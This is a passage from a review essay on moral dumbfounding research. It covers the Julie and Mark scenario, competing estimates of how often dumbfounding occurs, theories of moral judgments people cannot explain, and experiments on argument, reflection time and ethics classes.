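The check is weaker evidence that the newer rules are right. People who approve of the act have to type why, and they are unlikely to type that incest is wrong, so the procedure nearly guarantees a low error rate for them. The check also misses the opposite mistake, which is treating someone who has a reason as having none. A person who expects the siblings' relationship to suffer, but types only that the act is disgusting, is still counted as having no reason. And people who state a principle right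 after giving a verdict may have thought of the principle only after reaching the verdict.

A bigger problem with the consistency requirement is that it holds people to a principle hardly anyone believes. McHugh and colleagues take the harm principle to mean that it is wrong for two people to do anything that might cause harm. Only one of the 111 people in the study applied this to all three test cases, and the researchers concede that harm then becomes "practically redundant" as a ground for exclusion. Someone can think that rugby is worth its risks but that an evening's fun is not worth risking one's bond with a sibling. People who had just been asked about boxing or team sports also judged risky activities in general more leniently, perhaps because the examples reminded them of exceptions. The rise from 52 dumbfounded people to 69 in the table is therefore weak evidence of who has a harm-based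 reason.

### Harms that people do not think wrong

Later work by Royzman makes the harm principle harder for either side to use. In 2022 Royzman and Borislow examined "wrongless harms", acts that people consider harmful but not immoral. Kürthy and Sousa (2024) write in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* that Royzman and Borislow went through the conditions theorists have proposed for when harm is wrong, and for each one reported various harmful acts that met it but that people did not condemn. Royzman and Borislow concluded that no such condition explains judgments of wrongdoing.

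If they are right, a participant's expectation that Julie and Mark will come to harm does not by itself explain why the participant condemns them. This weakens both the exclusion rule that Royzman himself used in 2015 and the boxing test. If nobody judges by a general harm principle, a person's failure to apply one to boxing cannot show that worry about these two siblings played no part in their judgment.

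Kürthy and Sousa reply that people condemn a harmful act when they also see it as unjust. They adapted Royzman and Borislow's design, first to measure perceived injustice and then to vary it, and report that the results support their view. Royzman and Borislow answer that their own account, on which moral judgment draws on a "database of exemplars", fits those findings equally well, and that two of their earlier studies still count against the injustice theory. Neither side was studying dumbfounding. The injustice theory would explain why people tolerate boxing, where both fighters agree to the risk, but it does not readily supply the missing reason for condemning Julie and Mark, who also agreed.

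### Samples outside the West

All the earlier evidence came from Western or mostly Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh and colleagues gave the computer task to students in China, Indian nationals mostly living in India, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. For the mixed group, they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with two less likely to offend. One was the story of the family that eats its dead dog. In the other, a man breaks a promise to his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week.

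The table shows the share of people who admitted to having no reason, with the earlier samples for comparison. The figures for the mixed group are slightly higher than the published ones because they are percentages of the people who answered the question about that story, while the published figures are percentages of the whole sample.

| Sample | Heinz | Trolley | Incest | Cannibalism | Dog | Promise |
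|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, interview (31) | 0% | 10% | 32% | 26% | – | – |
| Ireland, computer (72) | 18% | 19% | 25% | 19% | – | – |
| Online, computer (101) | 12% | 16% | 16% | 19% | – | – |
| China (42) | 19% | 21% | 17% | 31% | – | – |
| India (181) | 11% | 26% | 18% | 24% | – | – |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) | 14% | 23% | – | – | 19% | 10% |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the cannibalism story, and 38% chose the admission. In the three groups that read four stories, 39% to 50% of people made an admission at least once. The admission is therefore not limited to Western students. The samples were still narrow, because the researchers found nearly all their participants through universities or among graduates, and the Indian and mixed groups answered in English.

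Henderson (2024), in *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, argues that dumbfounding may not occur in religious cultures, because people there can appeal to purity and respect, while the counterarguments in these experiments mostly concern harm. But most of the Indian participants were Hindu and most of the mixed group were Muslim, and their rates of dumbfounding were similar to those of the Western samples. In the 2017 experiments, people who scored higher on a religiosity scale were no more or less likely to be dumbfounded.

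McHugh and colleagues tested each rate against zero, and every one was significantly higher. This test is easy to pass because, by their calculation in the 2020 article, four people out of 53 are enough. Some people in any online survey click without reading, and others pick whichever answer saves them effort, so the rate would be above zero even if nobody was dumbfounded. Random clicking alone can't explain the results, since about half the participants would have to click at random to produce a rate of 16%. But admitting to having no reason also spares people from typing one, and the researchers did not measure how many chose that answer to save effort.

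Of the 42 Chinese students who answered the final question about Heinz, 28 chose an answer beginning "It's wrong", and eight of these chose the admission that they could not defend that judgment. Yet when the students rated the behaviour again immediately after, only ten rated it as wrong, so at least 18 had picked an answer that did not match their rating. None of the three options suited somebody who was neutral or undecided, so some of the eight may not have thought the behaviour was wrong.

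A better test would compare the taboo stories with an act that nearly everyone can explain is wrong, such as an unprovoked assault. The closest comparison in these data is the Heinz dilemma. The dumbfounding rate for the incest story, Julie and Mark, is higher than the rate for Heinz by seven percentage points among the Irish students who used the computer, four points online and seven in India, but slightly lower in China. On this comparison, the computer task shows hardly anything special about harmless taboos.

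McHugh and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. Because they expect dumbfounding wherever people classify acts by habit, they count the Heinz and trolley answers as further cases of it rather than as a baseline. The computer studies fit both interpretations. The interview found a much larger difference between the stories, with 29 dumbfounded responses to the two taboo stories and three to the other two, but it involved only 31 people and reintroduced the interviewer's possible influence on their answers.

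### Adding a memory task

If people have to work out their reasons after judging, a second task that occupies their minds (a "cognitive load") should make reasons harder to produce without changing the judgment. *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2018), reported four experiments in which people judged Julie and Mark while remembering a string of letters and numbers or a pattern of dots.

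The results were mixed. In the first experiment, with 66 students, 21 of 33 gave a reason without cognitive load, compared with 12 of 33 under load. The number who admitted they had no reason hardly changed, but more people under load said there was nothing wrong. The second experiment found no effect. In the third, load raised the share who admitted having no reason from 8% to 25%, and in the fourth it made no significant difference. Pooling all four experiments gave a significant effect, but the researchers called the findings inconclusive.

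The pooled result also calls for caution because, in the third and fourth experiments, the researchers excluded people who did badly on the memory task, which only the group under load had to do. In the second experiment, 38% of the people who engaged with the memory task admitted to having no reason, compared with 14% of those who did not, so the later exclusions could have raised the load group's rate of admissions even if load had no effect.

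In the same figures, participants who neglected the memory task were more likely to claim that they had a valid reason. This counts against the view that admissions of having no reason come mainly from careless participants. Part of the gap may be due to memory load on those who were trying to remember the dots, but there is no sign here that inattention inflates the rate of dumbfounding.

*Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a much larger test, with 1,686 people. The researchers preregistered their prediction and methods. Cognitive load reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding, but did not change people's judgments. This is the best evidence so far that giving a reason for a judgment takes mental effort that keeping the judgment does not. The result fits the intuitionist account, but it does not show that people had no reason for their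 judgments, because people under load may also struggle to recall or express a reason they already had.

### How common dumbfounding is

McHugh's and Royzman's teams disagree less about the data than about which participants to count as dumbfounded. In McHugh's three studies from 2020, 129 of 723 participants (18%) condemned Julie and Mark and said they could not think of a reason. Excluding those who agreed with a principle and had also stated it unprompted leaves 69, or just under 10% of all participants. Royzman's criteria leave only 11, or 1.5%. Royzman and colleagues' own final figure was 1.9%, so McHugh's studies reproduce their result under the same criteria.

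Royzman's figure had been 7.5% before the follow-up interviews. McHugh and colleagues object that pointing out people's inconsistencies is a form of social pressure. Their online participants had no interviewer to please, yet almost a fifth of them made the admission, so deference to a person in the room cannot be the whole explanation. But these participants read on screen that nobody had been harmed, much as Royzman's interviewer had told his students, and this may have led some of them to set aside a worry about harm in the same way.

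For Julie and Mark, the evidence from both camps is consistent with a dumbfounding rate of about 2% to 18% of the people asked. The bottom of that range depends on a rule that misclassifies half of those who see nothing wrong, and the top depends on taking every click at face value. About 10% seems the most reasonable estimate, although a proper baseline could lower it. Rates are higher when a determined interviewer asks the questions. In the Limerick interviews, 32% made an admission, and 58% counted as dumbfounded once unsupported declarations were included.

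The verdicts were much more stable than these estimates. Of the 502 people in the largest study, 379 called the act wrong before reading the counterarguments and 357 did so afterwards. Most of them said they had a reason, and those who said they had none still called the act wrong.

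## Where a judgment comes from when its holder cannot explain it

People can judge an act wrong without being able to say why, much as native English speakers accept "She told me the answer" and reject "She explained me the answer", though hardly any of them can state the rule that separates the two verbs. A speaker might reject the second sentence because it grates on her, because her mind applies a rule she has never put into words, or because she is used to saying it another way. She might also be relying on a rule that a grammarian could explain, or have learned from experience which phrasings make listeners stumble. Researchers have proposed a counterpart to each of these explanations for moral judgments. More than one could be true, but they differ on what a person would find by reflecting and on whether the judgment would survive that reflection.

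### A feeling of disgust

Haidt traces the verdict on Julie and Mark to disgust. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) describes Haidt's explanation that incest endangered the offspring of early humans living in small groups, so people evolved an automatic aversion to it. Facts about contraception do not remove the aversion, so the act still seems wrong.

If this is correct, an hour of rebuttal should not change the feeling. Someone reflecting alone might decide that the disgust was misplaced but would probably still feel it, just as a speaker who agrees that "explained me" is clear may still wince at it.

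Wheatley and Haidt reported in 2005 that people judged acts more severely when hypnosis had made them feel disgusted. The evidence from harmless-taboo scenarios is mixed. In Royzman's three-survey study, disgust did not predict condemnation once the researchers accounted for doubts about harm. Stanley and colleagues found that disgust closely tracked judgments of wrongness, but their participants may have used "disgusted" partly to mean "disapproving", which would inflate the link. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2022) cites several other papers that argue for a more measured view of emotion's role in moral judgment.

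Dumbfounding is weaker evidence that emotions drive moral judgments than it may seem. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi system moral psychology*, separate the claim that moral judgments are rapid and unconscious from the claim that emotions drive them. People's inability to explain a judgment suggests that an unconscious process produced it, but that process need not be emotional.

### Rules that people follow without knowing them

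Linguists find unspoken rules by comparing sentences that differ in one respect. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did the same with moral scenarios. They tested three principles:

- The action principle: causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.
- The contact principle: causing harm by touching the victim is worse than causing it without touching them.
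- The intention principle: harm used as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.

In one set of stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Frank can stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge, while Evan can stop it by pulling a lever that drops the man. Comparing Frank with Evan tests the contact principle, because only Frank touches the man. Dennis can pull a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar will hit him. Comparing Evan with Dennis tests the intention principle, because Evan needs the man's body to stop the boxcar and Dennis doesn't.

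The researchers had 332 online volunteers rate 32 scenarios from forbidden to obligatory. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicted. The volunteers then explained why they had rated the two scenarios in a pair differently, for up to five such pairs. The table shows what the 526 usable explanations contained. An explanation could count in more than one row.

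| Content of the explanation | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| A denial that the cases differ morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| A reason that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| A claim to have slipped, or facts added to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

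Most people could state the action principle, but few could state the intention principle, even though their ratings followed it. With the contact principle, many people worked out that physical contact with the victim had influenced their ratings and then decided that it shouldn't have. One wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". It would be odd to reason consciously from a principle and reject it minutes later, so Cushman and colleagues think these people judged by intuition and identified the principle afterwards.

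If hidden rules produce moral judgments, a few minutes of comparing cases can sometimes reveal a rule, which the person may then reject. The researchers did not ask for new ratings, so we don't know whether people who rejected the contact principle would have changed their judgments.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, studied the intention principle with about 5,000 visitors to a website. Among those who saw the story first, 89% said that Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, may turn it away from five people towards one. 11% said that Frank may shove a man in front of it. Because these stories differ in several ways, the researchers also wrote a more similar pair, in which Ned and Oscar each throw a switch. Ned can save the five only because the train hits one person, whereas for Oscar that person's death is a side effect.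 People approved of Oscar more often than Ned (72% to 56%). The same pattern appeared in every group large enough to test, whatever the participants' age, religion or education.

Most people could not explain these differences. Of 330 usable explanations for approving of Denise but not Frank, 70% did not cite any factual difference between the cases as the basis for the judgment. People who had read moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them cited one. For Ned and Oscar, three of 23 people did.

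These figures exclude 267 explanations of the verdicts on Denise and Frank, and 45 of 68 for Ned and Oscar, because people had left them blank or added assumptions, such as that the five would hear the train and escape. As with Julie and Mark, some of these people may have disbelieved the story and judged by what they thought would really happen. But the 2006 study suggests that people make up some of these assumptions on the spot. Its volunteers either said they had made a mistake or added facts to the story for 9% of the contact and intention pairs they had judged and 5% of the action pairs, although some of the same stories appeared in more than one kind of pair.

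Dwyer argues in *Moral dumbfounding and the linguistic analogy* (2009) that it makes sense for people to make moral judgments they cannot justify if moral judgment works like grammar. Speakers recognise the structure of a sentence, and people judging an act recognise who did what to whom and whether they meant to, without having to be able to state the rules they use. In *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010), Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser suggest that a small set of such rules could produce an unlimited number of moral judgments.

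Dwyer also uses the comparison to distinguish finding an act morally acceptable from judging it morally permissible. Linguists make a similar distinction, since a long, tangled sentence can be grammatical and still sound terrible. Someone could likewise find Julie and Mark's behaviour unacceptable without thinking it is morally forbidden. Asking whether it was "OK" does not distinguish the two reactions.

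The comparison with grammar has limits. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the action and intention distinctions also affect how people think about events outside morality, so the hidden rules may not be specifically moral. Railton doubts that people need an inborn faculty to acquire such rules, because general learning may be enough. Arguing about right and wrong is also an ordinary part of moral life, whereas people can speak a language well without debating its grammar.

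Hidden principles also explain the trolley cases better than they explain the incest story. Cushman and colleagues point out that a simple rule, that it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex, is enough to explain Haidt's results. People can state that rule but cannot justify it. Similarly, a speaker who says that you can't say "explained me" has described her usage correctly but may be unable to justify the rule.

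### Habits of classification

Perhaps the speaker has no rule and has just heard "explained to me" thousands of times. McHugh and colleagues think moral judgments can form this way. In their theory, judging an act means putting it in a category, such as morally wrong. Each time people treat an act as wrong, classifying it that way becomes more automatic, just as frequent travellers get faster at deciding what to pack. They may later abstract a general rule such as "don't harm people" from many cases, but the rule need not have guided their judgment of each one.

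People classify taboo acts consistently but seldom discuss them. They call incest wrong and change the subject. McHugh and colleagues mention that Scotland's public petitions committee dismissed a call to legalise incest without discussion. People pick up reasons for their judgments about many other kinds of act by arguing about them. They seldom argue about incest, so they have a firm verdict on it but no stored reasons.

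Support for the idea that a lack of discussion causes moral dumbfounding comes mainly from parallels outside morality. In research by Boyd and Keil, people struggled to explain why they had classified an imaginary creature as a cat or as something else. People are also often surprised to find that they cannot explain things they thought they understood. These findings make it plausible that dumbfounding is not limited to morality, but they do not show that a lack of discussion causes it. A direct test would be to teach people two new prohibitions, discuss the reasons for only one, and see whether they defend that one better.

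On this account, a person who thinks about their judgment for a few minutes will not recall a reason for it, because there is none to recall. They may invent one, but the judgment will not depend on it. Changes in practice should affect the judgment more than arguments do. McHugh and colleagues predict, for example, that people who make excuses for a friend who steals from work will gradually become more lenient about that kind of theft in general.

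A habit can also outlast its purpose. Railton always flips the light switch on his way down to the cellar, even when he is going to replace the burned-out bulb. In 2013 Fiery Cushman suggested that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge for a similar reason. Violent shoving has nearly always been bad in their experience, so the thought of it repels them even when it would save five lives. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2012, people were reluctant to hammer a trouser leg even though they knew it contained only a plastic pipe.

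### Reasons that other people hold

A speaker who cannot explain why "explained me" is wrong might correctly say that a linguist could. In *Like-Minded*, Sneddon (2011) develops a social explanation of dumbfounding that he first published in 2007. He argued that Haidt and Hauser both look for the cause in how an individual forms a moral judgment. Sneddon looks to moral reasoning, which he thinks people mostly do with one another. He compares it to navigation, which several people and their instruments can accomplish together.

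A community could have reasons for a prohibition that many of its members cannot state. In Haidt's interview, a student faces an interviewer who argues against them, with nobody there to help, so it is not surprising that the student runs out of things to say. Thinking alone for longer might not help, but talking with the right people could supply the missing reason. Researchers could test this by letting dumbfounded people consult others from their own community before answering.

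The existing evidence is indirect. Sneddon discusses Kohlberg's finding that prisoners reasoned at a less advanced stage about dilemmas set in their own prison than about dilemmas set elsewhere. This shows that surroundings affect moral reasoning, which Haidt and Hauser could also accept. It does not establish Sneddon's more distinctive claim that other people can be *part* of the reasoning process and not merely influence it.

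The community may also have no reason to offer, if all its members assume that someone else has one. And a reason that a person learns from others after making a judgment may have played no part in that judgment.

### Learned sensitivity to danger

People can learn from experience that a situation is dangerous without learning how to describe the danger. Railton argues that many moral intuitions come from learning of this kind. He begins with research on rats. When a rat in a familiar maze approaches a fork, activity in its brain's map of the maze runs ahead along each path. While it rests, the same map can generate shortcuts that the rat has never taken. Railton thinks people likewise use a learned model of the world to simulate what an act would lead to and what kind of person would do it. They experience the result as an intuition but cannot inspect the model that produced it.

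On this account, a listener who has spent years learning how families work would feel alarmed when she imagines Julie and Mark's night in the cabin. The interviewer can rule out pregnancy and discovery, but the listener's alarm may reflect many other things that she has never listed. She would be like a speaker who can tell that a sentence will confuse people before she can say what is wrong with it.

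Railton supports his theory with informal polls of his ethics students. He asked them about two ways of saving five workers from a trolley. In Wave, you wave the workers to safety, but another man sees you, steps onto the track and dies. In Beckon, you beckon a large man onto the track to stop the trolley with his body. In a recent class, 87% would wave but only 42% would beckon. No student would trust a friend more for beckoning, and 79% would trust the friend less. Railton suggests that students sense something callous in a person who could beckon the man, and that this is also why people object to pushing the man off the footbridge.

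McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) criticise these data in *To beckon or not to beckon*. Each poll covered only about 30 to 50 students, all taking an ethics course. Railton also did not control for the role of the man's death, which is a side effect in Wave and the means of saving the workers in Beckon. The researchers therefore wrote four stories, pairing each gesture with each kind of death, and gave them all to 305 students in Limerick. What the students would do depended heavily on whether the death was a means or a side effect, but not on whether the person waved or beckoned. The kind of death also affected how far they would trust the person.

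This result fits the intention principle, so Railton's polls cannot show that judgments of character produced the verdicts. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not refute his broader theory, since people could have learned to distrust anyone willing to use a death as a means. They also cite a meta-analysis that found only a small effect of the distinction between means and side effects, so the effect's size seems to depend on the stories and how researchers present them.

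If the intuition comes from a learned model of danger, it should weaken when a person accepts that the danger is absent. Verdicts on Julie and Mark stay steady, which would be evidence against the theory if listeners believed the story's assurances. Most of the students Royzman and colleagues questioned did not believe them, so they had no reason to update their models.

### Function without a stated reason

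A judgment can be useful even if the person who makes it cannot say how. In "The dog bit the man", listeners know from the word order who bit whom, and small children rely on this without being able to explain it. Rejecting "explained me" instead of "explained to me" has no such obvious use, because everybody understands both. Yet speakers correct both kinds of mistake with equal confidence, so neither their confidence nor their inability to explain a rule shows whether it is useful.

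A moral judgment may serve a purpose in general but not in a particular case. Disgust at incest, for example, may help prevent inbreeding but serve no purpose for a couple using two forms of contraception. But if listeners have learned how fragile family relationships are, their alarm may be a response to a real danger that Julie and Mark face. A person may also discover what their judgment responds to and decide that it doesn't matter, as some people did with physical contact.

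Reflection could therefore lead to different results for two judgments that seem equally inexplicable at first. The dissolution claim concerns an agent that finds no reason for a disposition. Such an agent might still discover that the disposition does something it values, though this could take much longer than an interview. That discovery would not make the judgment reliable everywhere, and Greene (2017) expects even well-trained intuitions to fail often in disputed cases.

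People can look for a judgment's function the way linguists look for a rule, by changing one feature of a case at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes. If listeners condemned Julie and Mark less once they truly believed the relationship was safe, this would suggest the judgment was partly a response to danger. If they condemned the act just as strongly, they might be following a habit or a rule. The rule could still be useful to families in general, but finding out would require comparing communities with and without it.

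## What argument and time to think do to moral judgments

A dumbfounding interview rebuts people's reasons for condemning Julie and Mark, but it gives them little positive argument that the siblings did nothing wrong and little time to consider one. Most people keep their verdict under these conditions, but they might not if they heard a better argument and had more time to think about it.

How much people change their judgments also depends on the act. In McHugh and colleagues' mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample, the share who condemned the family for eating their dog fell from 64% to 62% after participants read the counterarguments. The share who condemned the man for breaking his promise to visit his mother's grave fell from 30% to 19%.

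### Two minutes with an argument

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested the effects of argument and time to think in one experiment. 142 people from a Harvard study pool read about Julie and Mark, and then read either a strong or a weak argument that what the siblings did was acceptable. Some rated the act at once, while others had extra time to think first. These details come from *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, by Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, a Czech team that later repeated the experiment.

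The strong argument is that disgust at incest stems from the danger of inbreeding, as Haidt also holds, and so cannot justify condemning Julie and Mark, who used contraception. The weak argument is that brothers and sisters love each other, that making love is the ultimate expression of love, and that more sex between siblings would therefore put more love into the world.

The strong argument produced more approval than the weak one among people who had time to think, but the choice of argument made no difference among those who answered at once. This interaction between argument and time was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. It was still notable because Haidt had expected private thinking to overturn a strong intuition only rarely, and here a short pause seemed to be enough for people to respond to the quality of an argument.

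Herec and colleagues preregistered a replication with Czech and Slovak students at Masaryk University in Brno. They planned a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original, and ended up with 347 people. The students answered on their phones after lectures, and those in the delayed groups waited two minutes. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

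| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Two minutes to think | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The strong argument raised ratings by 0.15 points without extra time and by 0.14 points with it, so the extra time made almost no difference to the argument's effect. Neither the argument nor the extra time had a statistically significant effect on ratings.

The team then ran a second preregistered replication with 717 students. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares its main title with the original paper, reports both replications. In the second, the strong argument did produce more approval than the weak one, but the effect was very small and was no larger among students who had time to think. Together, the two replications had 1,064 participants, more than seven times as many as the original. The researchers conclude that the effect of combining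 argument and time either does not exist or depends on the sample or the setting.

They suggest that the Harvard participants, who found the act considerably more acceptable to begin with, may have been more liberal or more practised at this kind of reasoning. The first replication measured neither trait, so these are guesses. Most of the Czech and Slovak students in that replication firmly rejected the act, with 226 of the 347 choosing one of the two lowest ratings. Those ratings left the weak argument little room to lower them but gave the strong argument plenty of room to raise them.

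The strong argument also has a narrow target. It deals with disgust and inbreeding, but not with the most common objections, which are the doubts about harm and the appeals to moral norms that Royzman and colleagues heard from their students. Someone with either of those objections could accept the whole evolutionary argument and still condemn Julie and Mark. The replications are therefore good evidence that two minutes with this argument change very little, but weaker evidence about arguments in general. Nobody asked the students in the replications for their reasons, so we also don't know how many would have counted as dumbfounded.

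### Puzzles before dilemmas

Paxton and colleagues' other experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test instead of an argument. The test is a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers wanted to know whether solving such puzzles would prompt people to question their moral intuitions too.

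Participants also judged three dilemmas in which killing one person saves others. One involved pushing a man off a footbridge. In another, a woman hiding from soldiers must smother her crying baby, or the soldiers will find and kill everyone in the cellar, including the baby. In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024), people who did the puzzles first rated the acceptability of the killings at 3.77 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for people who judged the dilemmas first. The difference was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who did the puzzles first, those who solved more of them found the killings more acceptable (a correlation of 0.39), but the other group showed no such link.

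This result has not replicated well either. Pereira reports that Attie and Knobe (2017) found averages of 3.19 and 2.99 in a sample of about 300, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In Fereday's replication (2019), the group that did the puzzles first was slightly less accepting, at 3.54 compared with 3.66. Paxton and colleagues did find the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, Sophie's Choice, in which a mother must choose one of her children to die or lose both.

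The failures may have happened because the puzzles had become too well known to make anyone stop and think. Most of Fereday's participants had seen them before, so Pereira designed a new version with less familiar puzzles, such as how many months have 28 days (all of them). FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a student "rescue" of the experiment failed to reproduce the main result, as did a replication in a larger project on experimental philosophy.

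Even if the effect were real, we would learn little about dumbfounding from it, because nobody challenged the participants' judgments or checked whether they had reasons for them. Solving puzzles for a few minutes might make a person more careful, but it does not give them a reason to think that smothering the baby is right.

### Waiting, and arguing the other side

Extra time seems to change moral judgments little when people have nothing new to think about. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people either had to answer moral questions quickly or had to wait before answering. The hurried group took an average of 7 seconds on shorter questions and 21 on longer ones, while the delayed group took 17 and 49. The two groups did not differ significantly in their judgments of hypothetical cases or in the moral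 values they said they held. The delayed group still averaged less than a minute per question, which is a short time for reflection, though probably longer than most people spend on a survey question.

Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, had people produce the arguments themselves. In four experiments, participants judged either the footbridge version of the trolley problem, which provokes a strong intuition, or the version where a person flips a switch to divert the trolley, which provokes a weaker intuition. Before judging, some participants argued for the view they would normally take, some argued against it, and some did both. In the last two experiments, the researchers also varied whether participants waited two minutes and whether the wait came before or after the reasoning.

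Neither waiting two minutes nor arguing for their own side changed people's judgments. Arguing for the other side made their judgments less typical, but mostly in the switch case. The effect was strongest when people argued against their view and then waited. This is close to what Paxton and colleagues had proposed, since time mattered once people had an argument to think about. But people did not hold their judgment of the switch case very strongly, whereas Julie and Mark's story provokes a strong reaction in most people. If weakly held judgments are generally easier to change this way, that would help explain why the Czech and Slovak students' judgments barely changed.

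These participants could probably think of reasons on both sides, as people usually can in trolley cases. When reasoning changed anything, it changed their judgment of the case. The experiments did not test whether they had also revised a general principle.

### When looking for reasons strengthens a rule

Greene's research has encouraged the assumption that moral rules come from habit or emotion, so reflection must weaken judgments based on them and turn people's attention to consequences. In Greene's theory, people who judge it acceptable to kill one person to save five are reasoning about harms and benefits, while those who refuse are mostly responding to an automatic emotion.

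In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) told some people to think about reasons for their answers to a series of moral dilemmas, and others to rely on their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons followed moral norms more closely.

A single trolley case could not have shown this, because someone who refuses to push the man may be obeying a rule against killing or may simply prefer to do nothing. The researchers therefore used 48 dilemmas, varying whether the act did more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade it ("do not lie") or called for it ("help those in need"). They fitted a model with three parameters to the answers. In this model, a person answers according to the consequences with probability *C*. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability *N*. If they follow neither, they choose inaction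 with probability *I*. The chance that someone approves a forbidden act with good overall consequences is therefore *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). The other kinds of dilemma give different formulas, and together these allow the researchers to estimate all three probabilities.

Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports three experiments, with 165 people online, 249 undergraduates in a laboratory, and another 503 people online. Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) in all three, but raised sensitivity to consequences (*C*) only in the second. It shifted people towards action in the first experiment, towards inaction in the second, and neither way in the third.

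The third experiment also included a group who thought about their intuitions before answering, and they did not become more sensitive to norms. The time people spent on their answers did not explain the results either, so the results apparently depended on what people thought about rather than how long they thought.

The researchers did not control which reasons people came up with, so it is unclear why looking for reasons had this effect. Rules may be the easiest reasons to find. A person looking for a reason not to lie can immediately say that lying is wrong, whereas weighing the good and bad consequences takes more work. If so, this kind of reflection would favor rule-based judgments more than a dumbfounding interview does, because nobody tells the person that the rule is not a good enough reason.

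The finding depends on the model's assumptions, including that people accept the costs and benefits as the dilemmas describe them. Listeners often doubt what they are told about Julie and Mark, and they may doubt these descriptions too. The experiments compared groups given different instructions, so they show that a short search for reasons can make people's judgments more rule-based, but not that anyone gave up a judgment or a principle.

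### When the principle gives way

If a person's judgment about a case conflicts with a general principle they hold, they can restore consistency by revising either one. Paxton and colleagues looked only for changes in the judgment, while Horne, Powell and Hummel looked for changes in the principle in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015).

Participants in two experiments strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, which tells people to do whatever produces the best overall result. They then considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people judge that following the principle would be wrong. A well-known case of this kind in philosophy is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. After considering a single dilemma, participants agreed less with the principle, and the change persisted over several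 hours.

These people started with a reason, or at least a principle that could have served as one, that conflicted with the judgment they then made. They kept the judgment and revised the principle, much as one of the women in Royzman's three-survey study did after judging Julie and Mark. The counterexample works because the intuition about the case is so strong that people usually still think killing the visitor is wrong after being shown that their principle would require it.

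The result from Horne and colleagues shows that people can respond to an argument by reasoning sensibly and still end up with the intuition they started with. A researcher who measures only whether the verdict changed would miss any revision to the principle. The result does not show that principles always give way to intuitions, because the study used a dilemma on which nearly everyone agrees and a principle that few people have had to apply to hard cases. Participants may also have qualified the principle without abandoning it, deciding that one should *usually* do what saves the most lives.

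### A lesson, a course and a career

The studies so far gave people minutes at most to think. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues Cokelet and Singer tested something closer to how people encounter moral arguments in ordinary life. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read a philosophy article on their topic, then discussed it for 50 minutes in a group led by a teaching assistant. They could also watch a related video. The one on meat lasted 11 minutes, according to Scientific American.

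UC Riverside (2020) reported that in a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the lesson changed the opinion of about one student in seven. It also seems to have affected what they ate. Among the students who had studied meat, it fell from 52% to 45% of purchases, and Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reported no sign of a rebound during the two months of monitoring.

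The purchases are valuable evidence because students who might say something to please a teacher are less likely to choose their lunch for that reason. In 2020 another team, Jalil and colleagues, also found that students bought less meat after studying the arguments about it.

Schwitzgebel's team then ran a follow-up with 730 students. This time everyone read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes, and half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports that the students came to view factory farming more negatively, pledged to eat more plant-based food, and made dining-hall purchases consistent with those pledges.

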